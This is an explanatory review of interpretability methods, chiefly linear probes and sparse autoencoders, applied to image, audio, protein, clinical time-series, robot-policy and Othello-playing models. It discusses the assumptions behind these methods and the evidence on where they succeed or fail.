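# Interpretability tools beyond language models: vision, audio, proteins, time series and reinforcement learning

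## The tools and the assumptions they carry

Interpretability is the study of which properties of the input a trained neural network represents, in what form, and how those representations lead to its output. Much of the recent work concerns language models and relies on two tools. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the network's internal numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few recurring parts, which it learns without labels. Researchers now apply both tools to networks that classify images, process speech and music, model proteins, forecast time series, play games and control robots.

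Both tools make assumptions about how a network stores information. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the main assumptions as hypotheses that lack rigorous proof and that each hold in some settings and fail in others. Images, proteins and sensor readings differ from text in the respects that matter to these assumptions: whether the input comes in readable pieces, whether its properties change in steps or continuously, and how many properties are present at once.

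### Activations and probes

A language model cuts its input into word pieces, and an image model of the now common transformer type cuts a picture into square patches. At each position, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called an activation. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of DINOv2, an image model from Meta that learned from unlabelled pictures, with 768 numbers at each of 261 positions. Each activation in this model is an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction is a fixed pattern across the 768 numbers, and the dot product (multiply the matching numbers, then add the results) measures how far an activation points along it.

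A linear probe takes an activation h and computes softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are learned and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to measuring h along one direction and comparing the result to a cutoff. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, because a probe measures the network without changing it. They probed image classifiers. In one of them, ResNet-50, the probe error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

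A probe measures how easily a linear rule can extract information from a layer, not how much information the layer holds, because no layer can add information about the picture that the pixels lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same picture as a dump of hexadecimal digits. Both contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only in the photograph. They also tried probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A low error on a trained network therefore means little unless it is compared with the same probe's error on random weights.

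### The sparse autoencoder

A probe needs labels, and it finds only the concept that the researcher thought to look for. An SAE needs only activations. Take an activation x with d numbers and choose a dictionary size m, usually several times larger than d. The encoder computes a strength for each of the m dictionary entries, or features:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the matrix E is a detector for one feature, and training sets the offsets b and c along with the matrices. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

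x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is one feature's direction. The rebuilt activation is thus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength on this input. In the classic version, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds λ to the loss for each unit of strength. Without a penalty of this kind, a large dictionary could reconstruct activations using hundreds of entries at once, and nobody could interpret the result.

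Ideally, researchers would penalise the number of active features. But that number does not change when a strength changes slightly, so it provides no signal for gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains the SAE. The L1 sum does provide a signal, but it also introduces a bias. Suppose a single feature of true strength a accounts for an activation completely. Training then minimises (a − z)² + λz, whose minimum lies at z = a − λ/2, so the feature comes out too weak on every input. The SAE can also halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation, by halving all the strengths and doubling the length of all the directions. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing every column of D at length 1.

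Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each activation, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. This removes the bias and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. Large dictionaries still tend to contain many entries that never fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of entries were dead without countermeasures, and they reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million.

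TopK keeps the same number of features for every activation, however simple or complicated. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the n × k largest feature strengths across a batch of n activations. Say k is 2 and the batch holds two activations, one with strengths 9, 1 and 0.5 and the other with 8, 7 and 6. TopK keeps 9 and 1 from the first and 8 and 7 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, 9, 8, 7 and 6, so the first activation gets one feature and the second gets three. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the pooling, so the result for one input no longer depends on the others in the batch. On two language models, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average number of features, and it used anywhere from one to more than 80 features per activation. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether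 people could interpret the features any better.

Each of these engineering choices also builds in an assumption about the data. *Priors in Time* (2025) finds that training with BatchTopK is equivalent to assuming that feature strengths at different samples are drawn independently. This assumption is doubtful for any recording in which one moment resembles the next.

### The linear representation hypothesis

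An SAE can succeed only if activations really are sums of a few directions. Fel and colleagues give the hypothesis behind this a formal statement. There is a dictionary of c directions in a space of d dimensions such that every activation is a weighted sum of them, under three conditions:

1. There are many more directions than dimensions (c ≫ d).
2. The directions are nearly perpendicular. Each has length 1, and the dot product of any two, ignoring its sign, stays below some small number ε.
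3. Few are active at once. At most k of the c weights differ from zero, and k is much smaller than c.

Their SAE for DINOv2 has 32,000 directions for 768 dimensions and allows 8 active features per position. An SAE meets the first and third conditions by design, through its size and its sparsity rule. The standard loss doesn't enforce the second, so a researcher can train an SAE and then check how nearly perpendicular its directions are.

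Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, that directions describe some concepts. Much of the later argument is about concepts that seem to lie on curves instead, such as the orientation of a line, which seems to lie on a circle.

Most people who use an SAE also want a fourth condition to hold, that the directions match concepts a person can name. The other three conditions do not entail it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations by drawing 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and adding up about 20 of them at a time. There are far more directions than dimensions, most pairs are close to perpendicular, and few are active at once, but no direction stands for anything. A direction could also be meaningful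 without being one that people recognise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the example of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, which might rely on an important chemical structure that no chemist yet understands. Barez and colleagues adopt a broad definition that counts such a structure as a concept. Here "concept" means a property that a person can name, because under the broad definition the fourth condition could hardly fail.

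### Three features in two dimensions

The first condition, storing more features than there are dimensions, requires directions that overlap, because a space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. This is called superposition. The idea was partly motivated by neurons that respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* mentions one in an image model that fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must respond to more than one. But such neurons do not prove that a layer has more features than neurons, since Barez and colleagues point to work in which they arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

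In the smallest case, three arrows in a plane represent three features, each arrow of length 1 and at 120 degrees to the other two. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. A set of features is stored as the sum of their arrows, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of this sum with the feature's arrow, which gives the feature's strength minus half the combined strength of the other two.

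| True strengths | Readings | Readings with negatives set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, all the interference is negative. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which removes the interference and gives the right answer. When two equally strong features are active, ReLU still picks out the right pair, but at half strength. If one of the two is less than half as strong as the other, it is lost. Three equally strong features cancel, leaving the same activation as when no feature is active.

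A better readout could fix some of these cases, but not the last. The three arrows add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount changes nothing. Strengths of 1, 0 and 0 produce the same activation as strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. We can prefer the first answer only by assuming that few features are active, which is why superposition depends on sparsity. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 0.7% of inputs, compared with half of inputs if each is present 50% of the time. At 5%, the extra feature may be worth the occasional error.

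An angle of 120 degrees is not close to perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of only 0.03 or 0.04. Eight active features of strength 1 then produce interference of about 0.1, which a threshold easily removes, while 768 active features produce interference of about 1, as large as the signal.

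Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. The result is an existence proof on synthetic data with sparsity set by hand, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of it would carry over to real networks.

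### From pictures to text and back

The SAE's loss is older than language models and comes from the study of vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, cut small patches out of ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest and looked for 192 building blocks from which to rebuild them. Their cost function was the squared error plus a penalty on the activity of the blocks, and one of the penalties they tried was the absolute value, today's L1 penalty. The resulting blocks were short oriented edges at various scales, much like the patterns that excite simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. Their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) covered the case of more blocks than the input has dimensions. Alain and Bengio also introduced their probes on image networks, and Olah and colleagues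 (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for readable algorithms in the connections between neurons in such networks. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trace the TopK rule to an autoencoder that Makhzani and Frey built in 2013 to learn better image representations.

Language models became the main focus in 2023. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reported features that were easier to interpret than those of comparable methods in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). In October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reported similar results for a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). According to Anthropic's summary, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, they decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. By June 2024, Gao and colleagues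 had a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. From 2024 on, researchers applied the method to other kinds of model, usually with few changes. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies a BatchTopK SAE with 1,024 features to a network that generates molecules, and *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) starts from a TopK SAE on an image model.

These tools were only partly built for text. Their principle came from work on images, and work on text contributed the scale and the tests used to evaluate them. The tests may be harder to transfer to other kinds of data. Gao and colleagues judged their features partly by how well the language model still predicted the next word when the rebuilt activation replaced the original, and partly by whether a short pattern of words with gaps could describe when a feature fires. Neither test has an obvious equivalent for a patch of sky in an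 image or a stretch of a heartbeat recording.

### What there is to test

Put together, the tools assume that:

- the input comes in units that a person can read, so that looking at the places where a feature fires tells the person something;
- a concept corresponds to a straight direction, and more of the concept means further along it;
- the model stores more features than it has dimensions, which is the reason for using an oversized dictionary at all;
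- only a few features are active at any one position;
- each feature has one meaning.

Whether the tools "work" when one of these assumptions fails depends on what "work" means. In the plainest sense, an SAE works if it rebuilds activations accurately. This is usually scored by the share of variance explained, which was above 88% for DINOv2 in tests by Fel and colleagues. Scores like this can make an SAE look better than it is. When Gao and colleagues put their rebuilt activations into GPT-4, one common measure gave 98.2%, because it sets zero at the performance of a model with the activation removed entirely. By the measure they prefer, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. They also note that a wide enough dictionary could rebuild everything perfectly by keeping a separate entry for every activation, but would explain nothing. Korznikov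 and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. When some directions were active far more often than others, three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the true directions.

A second sense is that the SAE yields units people can name, but a name can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word *stop*" scores well in an automated test that mostly checks whether the explanation covers the cases where the feature fires, and hardly checks how often the feature fails to fire where the explanation predicts it should. A person who looks only at the examples where a feature fires most strongly can make the same mistake.

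The most demanding sense is that the tool finds what the model uses. Testing this requires an intervention, because a feature that people can name may be present in the activation without affecting the output, and one that matters may have no name. Stevens and colleagues encode the activation, set aside the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct, change the strength of one feature, decode, add the set-aside part back, and compare the model's output before and after. Adding that part back ensures that any difference comes from the feature and not from the SAE's errors. It also means that an SAE can pass this test with a poor reconstruction, because the model still receives everything that the SAE missed.

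## What takes the place of a word in images, sound, proteins and sensor data

To find out what a feature in a language model means, researchers can read the word pieces on which it fires most strongly, most of which make sense on their own. They can also find the words that the feature makes more likely. The model's final step multiplies an activation by a matrix with one row per word piece, which gives a score for each possible next piece. Multiplying the feature's direction by the same matrix shows which words it promotes, and researchers can compare these with the words that trigger it.

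Few other models offer both aids.

| Model | What one position covers | What a person can read from it alone | What the model puts out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | A word piece | Usually a word or part of one | A score for every word piece |
| Vision transformer | A square patch, often 14 or 16 pixels wide | A colour, a texture, perhaps part of an object | A vector for the picture or for each patch, sometimes class scores |
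| Speech encoder | A frame of sound, often about 20 milliseconds | Very little, since most speech sounds last several frames | A vector per frame, which a decoder may turn into text |
| Protein language model | An amino acid | One of 20 letters | A score for each of the 20 amino acids |
| Protein structure model | An amino acid, plus every pair of them | A letter, or two letters | Coordinates in space |
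| Forecaster | One value or a short stretch of a series | A number or a piece of curve | Future values, or probabilities for them |
| Robot policy | An image patch, a piece of the instruction, or a slot for the robot's state or next action | Depends on the slot | Motor commands |

A protein language model has an output vocabulary, but it is of little use for interpreting features. A biologist who learns that a feature makes leucine more likely still knows little about what the feature represents. Robot policies have no common output format. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares policies of 80 million to 7 billion parameters that generate actions in four ways. Two of these, diffusion and flow matching, build up an action over repeated steps, so no single multiplication translates a feature into a movement. The image model CLIP comes closest to text because OpenAI trained it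 to match pictures with their captions, so researchers can compare its final output with sentences. For other image models, researchers often have a second model caption the pictures on which a feature fires.

Another option is to use a different readable unit, such as an event in a robot's behaviour. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) extracts events from recorded runs of a robot policy without using the SAE, then scores each SAE feature against them. A person can recognise an event even if the individual activations behind it are meaningless on their own.

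Some positions do not correspond to any piece of the input. The DINOv2 model with 261 positions has 256 patches, one class token and four registers. The class token is an extra slot where the model gathers information about the whole picture. Registers are extra blank slots, which Darcet and colleagues introduced in 2023 because large vision transformers had been using patches of plain background as working space.

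### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

Researchers usually interpret an image feature by looking at the patches where it activates most strongly. This assumes that the feature represents what is in those patches. But in a transformer, attention moves information between patches at every layer, so after several layers the activation at a patch of sky can depend on anything in the photograph.

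Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, tested the assumption on the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. They trained a Matryoshka SAE for each layer on 500 million patches from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A Matryoshka SAE has a small dictionary inside a larger one, and the small one has to reconstruct the activation by itself as well as contribute to the larger one's reconstruction.

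Their method, Causal Feature Explanation, starts from the strength of one feature at one position and passes a relevance score back through the SAE's encoder and then the layers of CLIP. At each step, a rule called AttnLRP, which accounts for attention, divides the score among the inputs according to how much each contributed. Every patch of the picture ends up with a score for its part in making the feature fire. Han and colleagues call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field.

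For most features, the relevance map highlights the same place where the feature fires. One exception is a feature labeled "Despair". In the example image, it fires most strongly on a patch of background floor, but the relevance scores point to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature fires only when the pills appear with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the strongest patch would conclude that the feature detects floors.

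To check the attributions, Han and colleagues ran an insertion test. They started with a blank image, pasted in patches of the original one at a time, and measured how quickly the feature's strength recovered. They compared adding patches in order of relevance with adding them in order of the feature's own strength at each patch. The relevance order restored the feature faster across the layers, and it helped a little even for features that fire in the right place. AttnLRP did better than the three other attribution methods they tried.

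This is good evidence that where a feature fires is an unreliable guide to what makes it fire. It's weaker evidence for any particular label, because a few patches on a blank canvas look unlike anything in CLIP's training data, and a feature that fires only when pills and a frown are both present might represent illness or medication as easily as despair.

Han and colleagues also estimated how common such features are by inspecting the first 100 features at each layer and flagging those whose strongest patches did not match their receptive fields. They found few before layer 9, and all of those fired only at the class token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. They did the flagging by hand and call it inherently subjective. With 100 features per layer, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 8% to 22% for that peak. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because the first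 entries of a Matryoshka dictionary belong to its small inner dictionary, which has to cover as much as it can with few features and so probably contains more general features.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) replaced the human judge with a measurement. They took two crops of the same picture, offset diagonally by one patch, so that nearly all patches appeared in both crops with identical pixels. If a feature responds to what is in a patch, it should fire on the same patches in both crops. They measured how far each feature's firing pattern moved between the crops and averaged this over the five pictures on which the feature was strongest. The pattern barely moved for most features, but it moved a lot for a minority. In CLIP ViT-L/14, 4,881 of 32,768 features (15%) were unstable in this way.

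That is close to the figure from Han and colleagues, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. The two teams used different SAEs and different definitions, and Ro and colleagues put 29% and 32% of features in the unstable group in two other CLIP models. They also chose the cutoff for each model to fit the shape of its histogram. These results seem to show that a substantial minority of late-layer features in CLIP do not stay with a piece of the picture, but they don't support a more precise estimate.

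Ro and colleagues also found that the unstable features fire most strongly on a few patches in CLIP whose activations have an unusually large norm (length). These patches are mostly in plain background. The unstable features had an average activation of 172 on these patches and 3 on ordinary ones, while the stable features averaged 25 on these patches and 52 on ordinary ones. Darcet and colleagues had found that such patches lose local detail and carry information about the whole image. Small changes in the surroundings change which patches take on this role, which explains why the features jump. "Despair" on the floor may be a case of this, although Han and colleagues did not report the norm of that patch.

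When Ro and colleagues subtracted the stable features from the activations of ViT-L/14, a linear probe's score for labelling the parts of a scene fell from 26.7 to 13.9. Subtracting the unstable features lowered it only to 26.4. This fits the idea that the stable features carry local detail, but the stable group is almost six times as large, and removing the larger group would do more damage under most ways of splitting the dictionary.

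Registers were meant to take over the role of high-norm patches. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on the two kinds of position in small DINOv2 models. They described register features as mostly about objects and high-norm features as mostly about texture and background. However, they based these descriptions on captions of the image patches associated with each feature's strongest activations, and for the reasons already given, there is little reason to trust that those patches show what the features at these positions represent.

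Varma and colleagues' ablations are more informative, though not as evidence about features. Removing the five strongest register features from each picture reduced the similarity between the model's original and altered patch representations by 48%, and removing the five weakest reduced it by 47%. If the content of the features mattered, removing the strongest five should have done far more damage. Varma and colleagues conclude that the registers work as a shared buffer, because replacing one of the four with its average had almost no effect, while replacing two cut the similarity by about half. The feature ablations may have a simpler explanation, which is that much of the damage could come from the SAE's poor reconstruction. As they describe the procedure, they decode the edited features without adding back what the SAE missed, and their register SAE rebuilt activations with a cosine similarity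 of only about 0.63 to the originals.

The location where a feature fires can still be informative. *ClasSAE* (2026) trained an SAE on patches from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and gave every patch the label of its whole picture, so a patch of grass in a photograph of a cat counted as "cat". In a picture with a Siamese cat and a Staffordshire terrier, the features assigned to each breed still fired on the right animal. This is only one picture, but the labels contained no information about location, so that information must have come from the model's activations. In DINOv2, however, Fel and colleagues found features that fire everywhere except on the object they concern.

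Han and colleagues point out that attention mixes positions in language models too. The feature that fires on "stop" in "don't stop" depends on "don't". The problem is easier to notice in text because a researcher normally sees the surrounding sentence, and in a GPT-style model the cause must be at that word or earlier. In an image, the cause can be anywhere, and a heat map draws the eye to where the feature fires.

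### One position or the whole input

If individual positions are hard to interpret, researchers can train the SAE on a summary of the whole input. In a vision transformer, the class token serves as this summary. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) trained SAEs with 24,576 features on one such model, which explained 99.3% of the variance at the class token, compared with 94.7% at the patches and 94.8% at all positions together.

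The higher score does not make the class token the better choice, because an SAE can reconstruct it well with very few features. In the same model, an SAE trained on the class token after the third block explained 99.98% of the variance, but only 0.07% of its features ever fired. That is about 17 features, of which 16 were active on average for each picture. At that depth the class token varies in only a few ways from picture to picture, so it is easy to reconstruct but has few features to find. The share of features that fired was highest after block 11, at 14%.

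*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar change in CLIP, where the class token goes from few active features to many around layers 6 and 7. Each patch had 300 to 700 active features, compared with 20 to 50 for a word piece in the language model GPT-2. The count depends partly on how strongly training penalises feature activity, but the large gap suggests that a patch is a much less basic unit than a word piece.

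Where a model has no class token, researchers can average each feature's strength over all positions. A feature with strength 10 at one of 256 patches and zero at the rest averages about 0.04, while a feature with strength 0.5 at every patch averages 0.5, more than ten times as much. Averaging therefore favours diffuse properties, such as lighting or style, over small objects. Taking the maximum instead preserves the small object but makes one bird and a flock of birds look alike, and both methods discard the feature's location.

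The order of pooling and applying the SAE also matters. If researchers average the activations first, the SAE receives a mixture of everything in the picture. With 8 active features at each of DINOv2's 261 positions, the average could contain up to 2,088 features, though usually fewer, because neighbouring patches share many. An SAE that relies on few features being active may then fail, even if the features at each position were sparse. Applying the SAE at each position and pooling the feature strengths afterwards avoids this but requires processing many more activations.

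For robot policies there is no general answer yet. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* finds that whether an SAE benefits from mean pooling depends on the policy's architecture. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* cites a finding by Grant and colleagues that each position must be processed separately for the robot's actions to stay accurate. This makes sense for interventions, because a policy needs its camera patches and its instruction at separate positions, and one averaged vector cannot replace them.

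### Dictionaries for pairs, episodes and functions

Some researchers have instead changed the SAE itself, so that a dictionary entry has the shape of the thing they want to find.

Protein structure models compute activations for pairs of amino acids as well as for single ones. Boltz-2, which predicts how proteins fold and how strongly small molecules bind to them, keeps 384 numbers for each amino acid and 128 for each ordered pair. A protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 such pairs. A plain SAE applied to the pair activations would produce a separate set of features for each pair, and it would miss any concept that the model spreads across both kinds of activation.

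Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, start by compressing the pairs. They use a singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, to summarise each amino acid's role in the pair table with 128 numbers: 64 for its role as the first member of a pair and 64 for its role as the second. They attach these to the amino acid's own 384 numbers and encode the result h with a dictionary of 16,384 features. Each feature has three directions in the decoder. One helps to rebuild the amino acid's own activation, and the other two help to rebuild its pairs:

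ẑᵢⱼ = R hᵢ + C hⱼ + b

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the feature strengths of the two amino acids, R and C hold the directions for first and second members, and b is a constant.

This reduces the number of feature sets from 90,000 to 300, but the formula limits what they can express. Each rebuilt pair is the sum of a part that depends only on i and a part that depends only on j. Suppose amino acid 1 touches 2, and 3 touches 4, with no other contacts. Any linear score for contact should then be high for the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) and low for (1, 4) and (3, 2). But under the formula, the first two scores always add up to the same total as the last two. PairSAE can record that an amino acid is of a kind that forms contacts, but its rebuilt pairs can't fully record which amino acids touch each other.

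Migliorini and colleagues tested the features against UniProt, a database of protein annotations. For 29% of the annotated concepts, the better of their two dictionaries had a feature that matched amino acid by amino acid with an F1 score of at least 0.5 (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of cases that the feature catches). One feature reached 0.79 for disulfide bonds, which link two parts of a protein chain. For single neurons in ESM-2, a protein language model, the figure was 0.8% of concepts. This gap is weak evidence for the new design, because both the model and the method differ and neurons are a weak baseline. Migliorini and colleagues do not report results for the natural comparison, a plain SAE on Boltz-2's amino acid activations, so it is unknown whether their design improves on one.

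In hospital records, a concept such as kidney failure involves several measurements over many hours, so no single reading shows it. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied models that use data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict outcomes such as death. They arranged the activations in a grid of hours by up to 135 variables. Each of their 1,280 dictionary entries rebuilds at most three variables and is active only within up to four bell-shaped time windows, called islands. An entry covers the same variables for every patient, but the position and width of its windows adapt to each one. A second small network, the selector, learns which islands matter for each prediction.

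For one patient who died, the dictionary gave a readable sequence of declining kidney function around hour 20, acute kidney injury around hour 33 and coma around hour 46. A plain SAE's top ten features for the same patient fired on every patient in the data, and their automatic labels contradicted each other, describing the patient both as stable and as needing drugs to maintain blood pressure.

It is less clear whether the islands also explain the predictions better. Yeo and colleagues tested this by replacing the readings each method rated most important with a nearby value from the same patient and recording how much the predicted risk changed. The temporal-island SAE scored 0.149. A plain SAE scored 0.023 without a selector and 0.155 with a modified selector that Yeo and colleagues built for it.

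| Version | Change in predicted risk | Agreement with clinical severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full temporal-island SAE | 0.149 | 0.756 |
| Without time windows | 0.145 | 0.777 |
| Without the limit on variables | 0.061 | 0.629 |
| Without the push towards one organ system | 0.184 | 0.734 |
| Plain SAE, no selector | 0.023 | 0.487 |
| Plain SAE, modified selector | 0.155 | 0.568 |

The last column shows how well the important readings match a standard score for organ failure, where 0.5 is chance. The plain SAE still scores far lower on this measure, and its modified selector needed extra information about which variables go with which feature. But removing the time windows hardly changes either number. As Yeo and colleagues acknowledge, the islands mainly make the dictionary easier to read. Some of that readability comes directly from a training reward for entries in which at least two of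 the variables come from the same organ system. The share of such entries is 92% with the reward and 37% without it. Four clinicians gave a sample of 30 labels average ratings of 4.1 to 4.4 out of 5, though they often disagreed about individual labels.

The method also depends on each position's activations still representing the input at that position. On STraTS, one of the five hospital models, the method scored only 0.016, while simpler attribution methods reached about 0.07. STraTS averages each position's old and new activations at every layer, and Yeo and colleagues suspected that this made the positions too alike. When they replaced the averaging with a standard layer and retrained the model, the score on one task rose from 0.015 to 0.044, close to the simpler methods' scores. The data and SAE design were the same, so the failure in this case came from the model's architecture.

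Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) move furthest from the word-like unit in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*. A plain SAE gives each feature a single strength, so an SAE applied to a whole image needs different features for the same pen stroke on the left and on the right. Their version gives each feature a map of strengths across the image. The decoder places the feature's pattern wherever its map is active and adds up the results, an operation known as convolution. Sparsity rules allow only a few features to be active in an image, and each in only a few places. The network stores the patterns as combinations of waves, so it can produce them at any resolution.

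When a handwritten digit moved across a series of frames, the plain SAE kept switching to new features. The neural operator kept the same features and moved their maps, although it had been trained on the frames as separate images. After training on images 28 pixels wide, it could also represent larger ones, on which the plain SAE's error rose sharply. It needed about a tenth as many features for a given accuracy, but this overstates its advantage because a map holds many numbers where a plain SAE has one. Tolooshams and colleagues say the two kinds of sparsity are not directly equivalent. The neural operator also needs more computing time and memory.

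They trained it on images, not on a network's activations, so it has not yet been used to explain what any network does. They suggest applying it to activations next. The design works best when neighbouring positions resemble each other, and they advise against using it for data such as tables, where the order of the columns is arbitrary. Vision transformer patches are an intermediate case. Most resemble their neighbours, but the high-norm patches in CLIP do not, and the features that are least local fire on those patches.

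## Whether a model uses what a probe can read: game-playing agents and robots

A probe can find a concept in an activation even when the model's output doesn't depend on that concept. Games and robots are useful for studying this because the output is an action, so a researcher can change an activation and see whether the agent moves differently. In a game, the researcher also knows the true state of the board.

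A concept is decodable if some classifier, however complicated, can predict it from the activations. It is linearly decodable if a linear probe can predict it, which is not true of every decodable concept. The model uses the concept if changing the activations that encode it changes the output in the way the concept implies. A concept can be linearly decodable even if the model doesn't use it.

A flexible probe might learn to work out the concept for itself instead of reading it from the activations. To test for this, researchers use a control task, in which they give the inputs random labels and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If this probe succeeds, success on the real concept is weak evidence that the activations encode it. Researchers also train the probe on the raw input, in case the concept was already easy to read there, and on an untrained network, as Alain and Bengio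 did.

Only an intervention can test the third claim. The researcher edits the activation until the probe's reading changes, lets the model continue, and compares the outputs. Interventions need a control too, usually an edit of the same size in a random direction, because a large enough edit in any direction will disrupt a network.

### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares on which players can place discs, and it learned to predict legal next moves. Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, it received no rewards, and nothing in its training favoured winning. Its main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves. It never saw a board or the rules, but its top prediction was illegal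 only 0.01% of the time. A model trained without one of the four opening moves, and therefore without a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, compared with 27–29% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but no lower than 25% on the random network. The board seemed to be decodable only with nonlinear probes.

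Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model with different labels. They labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. The linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly higher than the nonlinear probe's accuracy with the black and white labels.

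Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other. But a linear probe gives each direction a fixed weight, and "mine" has to count towards black on one move and towards white on the next. A nonlinear probe can combine "mine" with whose turn it is, which is probably how the earlier ones succeeded. The old linear score fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised empty squares but guessed at colours would score 53% plus half of the other 47%, or about 76%.

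A linear probe may fail because the researcher chose the wrong concept, not because the model stores it nonlinearly. Othello spectators label the discs black and white, but the rules treat both players alike, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful for finding legal moves. However, if researchers may redefine a concept until a linear probe works, the linear representation hypothesis becomes hard to refute. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects, which could count as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Evidence that doesn't come from the probe helps justify the choice of concept. In Othello-GPT, some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits "mine" and "yours".

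Both teams also tested whether the model uses its representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until their probe's output showed one disc as flipped, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 with a simpler edit, adding the probe's direction to the activations at the model's layers. They could also erase a disc, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

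A smaller version of the model shows that a linearly decodable concept can go unused. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer Othello model makes legal moves about 95% of the time, and that linear probes decode the board state from its activations about as well as from the first layer of larger models. But intervening on that represented board state did not change the model's moves as it should have, though it did in a model with four layers and one attention head.

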